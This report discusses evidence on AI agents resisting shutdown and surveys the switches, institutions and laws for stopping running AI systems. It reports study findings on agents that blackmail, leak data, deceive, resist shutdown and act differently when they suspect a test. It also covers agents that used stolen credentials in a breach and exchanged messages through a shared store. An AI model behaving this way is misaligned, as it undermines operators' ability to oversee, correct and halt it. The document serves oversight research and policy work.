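Blackmail occurred in 0.3 per cent of the scenarios designed to tempt agents into it. These agents always had a safe solution available, whereas Lynch and colleagues had left their models little alternative to blackmail. Chen and colleagues also suggest that developers have trained models heavily against blackmail and resistance to shutdown, because blackmail is clearly illegal and resistance to shutdown is a well-known danger. Leaking sensitive data (41.5 per cent) and deception (37.0 per cent) were much more common.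 GPT-4o's judgements seem reasonably reliable, since people who checked a sample of 60 runs agreed with it about risky actions 95 per cent of the time.

These results are a good reason not to treat shutdown resistance as the typical failure of current agents. But frequency isn't all that matters, because shutdown resistance makes it harder for people to stop an agent when they notice another failure, such as a data leak.

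The benchmark also shows that developers who check only a model's stated opinions can greatly underestimate the risk. When the researchers described the harmful action to GPT-4.1 and asked whether it was ethical, the model approved in about 3 per cent of cases. When it acted as an agent, it took a harmful action in 20 per cent.

### Suspected tests and goals from training

Models that suspect they are being tested may resist shutdown more or less than they otherwise would. In DeepMind's basic maths test, Gemini considered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of its failures. After it was told to comply, it failed less often, but it considered this possibility in 89 per cent of the remaining failures. A member of the DeepMind team compared this to an escape room, where players who hear that taking a key will end the game assume they have to find a way round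 the rule. Such suspicion makes resistance more likely, whereas a model that thinks researchers are checking its obedience has a reason to comply more readily than it would in real use.

Biyani and colleagues tried to make their tests less obvious by using recordings of real work. Two other AI models read the transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from a test. SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the shutdown request and 0.79 after it, close to the 0.81 the same judges gave a separate set of genuine transcripts. Transcripts from the other two collections scored about 0.95 or more. The low resistance on SWE-chat is therefore somewhat better evidence about real use, though the tested agents may have judged their situation differently from the two models.

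Biyani and colleagues also measured only what happened after a request arrived. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would have received a perfect score. The blackmail experiment gave models a chance to act in advance, but the pressure on them was so artificial that the results cannot show how often they would do so in normal work.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns the unintended goals from training that worry Bengio most. In the maths and programming tests, the user supplied the goal that conflicted with stopping. The models that blackmailed without a conflict over goals may have been acting on something from training or reacting to the dramatic story they were given, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. A member of the DeepMind team said in the discussion that he would expect stronger resistance to shutdown if the threatened goal had come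 from training.

Biyani and colleagues recommend sending stop requests to models that researchers have trained to have bad goals. This could show whether a model that readily gives up a user's task would give up its own goal as easily.

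## Who can stop a running system: switches, institutions and law

Even a model that obeys every genuine request to stop will keep running if nobody sends one. Somebody has to notice the trouble, have the authority to act and be able to reach a working control. Perez therefore thinks the phrase "kill switch" leaves out most of the problem. He treats stopping a system as a task that institutions have to organise, and asks four questions about any such arrangement: what can technically be stopped, who may order the stop, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision.

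### From an escalator to an agent

On an escalator, all four answers are simple. A button stops the machine at once, anyone may press it, and the danger is visible and takes no expertise to recognise. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The first case shows that a working button is not enough, though one rescue does not prove that the campaign worked.

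A chemical plant is hard to stop because an abrupt halt can cause the accident that operators are trying to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check, so trained operators have to shut it down in a set order. The person who sees the danger may also lack the authority to act. After a 2012 refinery fire, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown and the operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. Operators can also misread the evidence. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, they attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault, and a toxic gas killed four workers.

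On a railway, stopping one train endangers the train behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules required the guard of a stalled train to go back three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rails to warn the next driver. Railways also have to make sure a stopped train stays stopped. In 2013 firefighters at Nantes, Quebec, put out a fire on a parked oil train and shut down the locomotive that supplied its air brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people.

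An AI agent can present all these difficulties at once. One company may supply the model, another run the scaffold and a third own the servers, so each can stop only part of the system. A sudden halt may leave work half finished, while instructions the agent has already sent continue to take effect elsewhere. The developer usually holds most of the evidence, and the agent may have falsified some of it. A capable agent might also resist being stopped.

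### Where people can apply a stop

A model can act only through its scaffold, so people can stop it from outside by revoking the scaffold's credentials (its passwords and digital keys), closing its accounts or cutting its connections, no matter what the model writes. Perez identifies six places to intervene, each with its own weakness.

| Where people intervene | Who usually controls it | What may continue |
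|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model developer | Instructions it has already issued |
| Connections to tools and services | Company using the agent | The scaffold may retry or find another route |
| The scaffold's server | That company or a cloud operator | Someone or something may restart the scaffold elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Model developer | The scaffold, with its earlier requests still in progress |
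| Computing chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls restrict buying chips, not running them |
| Electricity | Utility or data centre | Effects on other systems, while the logs may be lost |

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agent has scheduled a payment for midnight and started a program on a rented server. If the developer stops the model, the bank will still send the payment and the program will keep running. The bank can cancel the payment, but it doesn't know about the program. A complete stop requires a record of everything the agent has started and cooperation from whoever controls each part.

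These outside controls are valuable because they do not depend on the agent's consent, but they are less effective if the agent has gained access nobody gave it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had collected stolen credentials, so revoking only the ones OpenAI had issued might not have stopped them. Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own defences before it knew where the attack came from. The agents also sent each other messages through a shared software store, which is another place to intervene that the table does not list.

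Some researchers propose building a control into the chips. A chip would work only while its licence was valid, and the manufacturer or a regulator would have to renew the licence periodically. If nobody renewed it, the system would stop, instead of running until somebody noticed a problem. This would achieve little if officials renewed every licence automatically, and it would not affect chips without the mechanism.

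Open-weight models are the hardest case for any rule about switches. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A cloud company can still shut down a server that runs a copy, and a bank or website can close the accounts an agent uses. That may be enough to stop a large commercial service, but not a copy on private machines in a country that will not cooperate. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore gives up any reliable way to shut the model down.

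### What stopped AI systems that did harm

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, to see how often anyone had stopped the system involved. He had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify 1,400 incidents using rules he had set in advance. He resolved their disagreements by a fixed procedure and removed cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

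Nobody and nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80 per cent. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a Californian shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but the study records no stop.

In most of the other 241 incidents, an institution stopped the system. Companies and other private bodies did so in 76 incidents, government agencies in 58, courts in 41, and platforms or cloud providers in 34. Technical stops built into the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

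Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632 a stop was possible but something was missing, which he classified as legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and as technology in 126.

Authority was the missing element in 87 per cent of cases where the system had no agency, but technology was missing in 30 of the 35 cases (86 per cent) where the system acted over several steps with little supervision. This suggests that new legal powers alone will not make agents stoppable. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so the study provides little evidence about the language-model agents that companies now sell.

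Only two of the 1,213 incidents in the database involve a system resisting being stopped. A Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and xAI's chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither is good evidence of a system planning to avoid shutdown. However, half the incidents date from early 2024 or before, so the database mostly covers systems less capable than those of late 2026.

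The 80 per cent figure is not the failure rate of AI off switches, because people are more likely to report a harm that ran its course than one that somebody prevented. The classifications are also uncertain. The two models' answers matched in 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez resolved the differences, and also rechecked 24 difficult cases where the answers matched, changing five.

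The finding that authority was usually missing depends heavily on one rule. Perez told the models to classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as a legal gap, because he thought the main problem was the lack of a duty to remove it. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those cases were counted as technical gaps instead, the legal share would fall from 80 to 41 per cent. The evidence that institutions stop more systems than built-in switches do is stronger because it does not depend on this rule.

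### What existing laws require

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or be able to stop it: the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and a Californian one. Most of these requirements apply to a service or one use of it. California's law, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-generated content. Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system.

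The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, with duties that apply in stages. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and education. A human overseer must be able to interrupt such a system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button. A company using the system must suspend it if the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, but may depend on the developer for the information needed to judge that.

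Under Article 93, the European Commission may require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, which can underlie many different systems. It may fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This gives the Commission serious power over what companies may sell, but does not provide a procedure for halting an agent during an attack.

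Korea comes closer to an emergency power. Under a 2020 provision, the head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. They must comply unless they have good cause to refuse. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function, so a company might cite the lack of one as good cause. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because no particular agency is responsible for using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister, after an investigation, order a company to end a violation, but adds no power to halt a running system.

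Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, most clearly assigns responsibility for stopping a system. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies may require them to suspend it. For systems that were already running when the law took effect, officials may act on a risk of serious harm without waiting for an incident. This power lasts only for a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance.

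None of these laws sets out the order in which to stop an agent's parts, or what has to happen before it may run again. Aviation shows what such rules could look like. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed before it could fly.

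Many developers train models to accept shutdown, but Perez finds that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain no plan for halting a model already in use. Those frameworks cover delaying or withholding development or release.

### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

The United States has no AI law that lets officials halt a running system, but in June 2026 its government caused one to be halted. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

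Perez uses the episode to show how little a technical switch settles. Anthropic could and did cut off access, but the dispute was about the other three questions. The government relied on export-control powers, which were not designed for stopping AI systems. It cited a demonstrated way of bypassing Fable's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

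Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It then trained a classifier to block the bypass, and access returned in stages until Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. The steps resembled the aviation procedure of halt, repair, check and return to service, but the company and the government had to improvise them.

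### Bills that would create a power to stop

Two years earlier, California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, its training and every modified version under their control, and to state in advance when they would do so. The bill exempted copies outside their control. This avoided requiring the impossible of open-weight developers, but it would also have let those copies keep running. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

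The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would go further by letting the government order companies to restrict or shut down their AI systems. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing outputs, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data and confirm that it had complied, and officials would then verify this.

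A system would cause a reportable incident if it sabotaged a lawful shutdown instruction, hid an ability from a monitor or pursued a goal that its developer and operator did not intend, even if it hurt no one. Unintended conduct that killed at least ten people or did $100 million in damage would also count. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, which is slow for an agent that can do serious damage within hours.

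The bill's coverage has larger gaps. It applies to systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing, and only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the bill leaves out a new model in its first calendar year. It might also leave out developers who publish weights for download, because it refers to access through a hosted service or similar means. The Secretary would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, taking into account how developers release weights, so regulators could close both gaps.

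Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it might not have covered that breach. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and the breach began in a test of an unreleased model. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but the model's unreleased status would still be an obstacle to applying the bill. In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

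Britain has so far sought an international agreement instead of a statute. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an agreement on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. His statement gives no one the power to stop an AI system, and negotiators would still have to settle who could order a stop across borders.

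### Who might abuse the power

A government that can shut down AI services could use that power to punish a company it dislikes, help a competitor or silence a service its critics use. Chip licences would make this easier, since officials could disable a system by not renewing its licence. If companies make the decision instead, they may keep running a system that should be stopped, because stopping it would lose them money. A company could also cut off a customer for commercial reasons and call it a safety measure.

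Perez proposes that companies maintain the controls for stopping an AI system and that a public agency have the authority to order cloud providers and others to use them, but only to avert serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons for each order, name the activity to be stopped, and state the conditions for restarting it. Each order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was necessary. Affected companies could seek a prompt review.

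The AI Kill Switch Act contains some of these protections. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and the Secretary would have five days to answer, with silence counting as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. But the request to reconsider would not suspend the order. The order would have no expiry date, and the Secretary would not have to say when the system could restart. A short time limit on orders would be a better protection than suspending every disputed order, which would be dangerous in a real emergency.

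Court review can also offer less protection against a shutdown order than it appears to. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. After a judge blocked the order as too broad, the department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court later held that this was not contempt, because the judge's ruling covered only the first order. Meanwhile, drilling rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A mistaken order to stop an AI system could likewise do damage that a later court victory would not repair.

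### When essential services depend on the system

The more useful an AI system becomes, the more harm people may do by stopping it. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that rely on models the government might shut down. The harm could be far worse if hospitals or water suppliers lost systems they rely on. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, and the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to consider the same risk when writing the rules.

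Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and so shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even after the agent was stopped, the plants would need days to recover. Israel already depends on such plants, and in September 2026 a bloom of bacteria shut down most of its desalination capacity.

He proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service going without AI, enough to sort patients by urgency, authorise payments or maintain the water supply. Where an agent controls physical equipment, he would also require a manual control that anyone present could use to begin a safe stop. These measures cost money, because organisations have to keep trained staff and backup equipment they may rarely need, but they would help keep an agent from becoming indispensable.

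Perez would also delay some irreversible actions. A bank could hold an agent's transfer before completing it, and a storage company could keep deleted files recoverable. This would give people a chance to intervene even if they noticed the problem late, but agents would lose some of the speed that makes them valuable. He would therefore delay only actions whose potential harm justifies it, and make exceptions where waiting would be dangerous.
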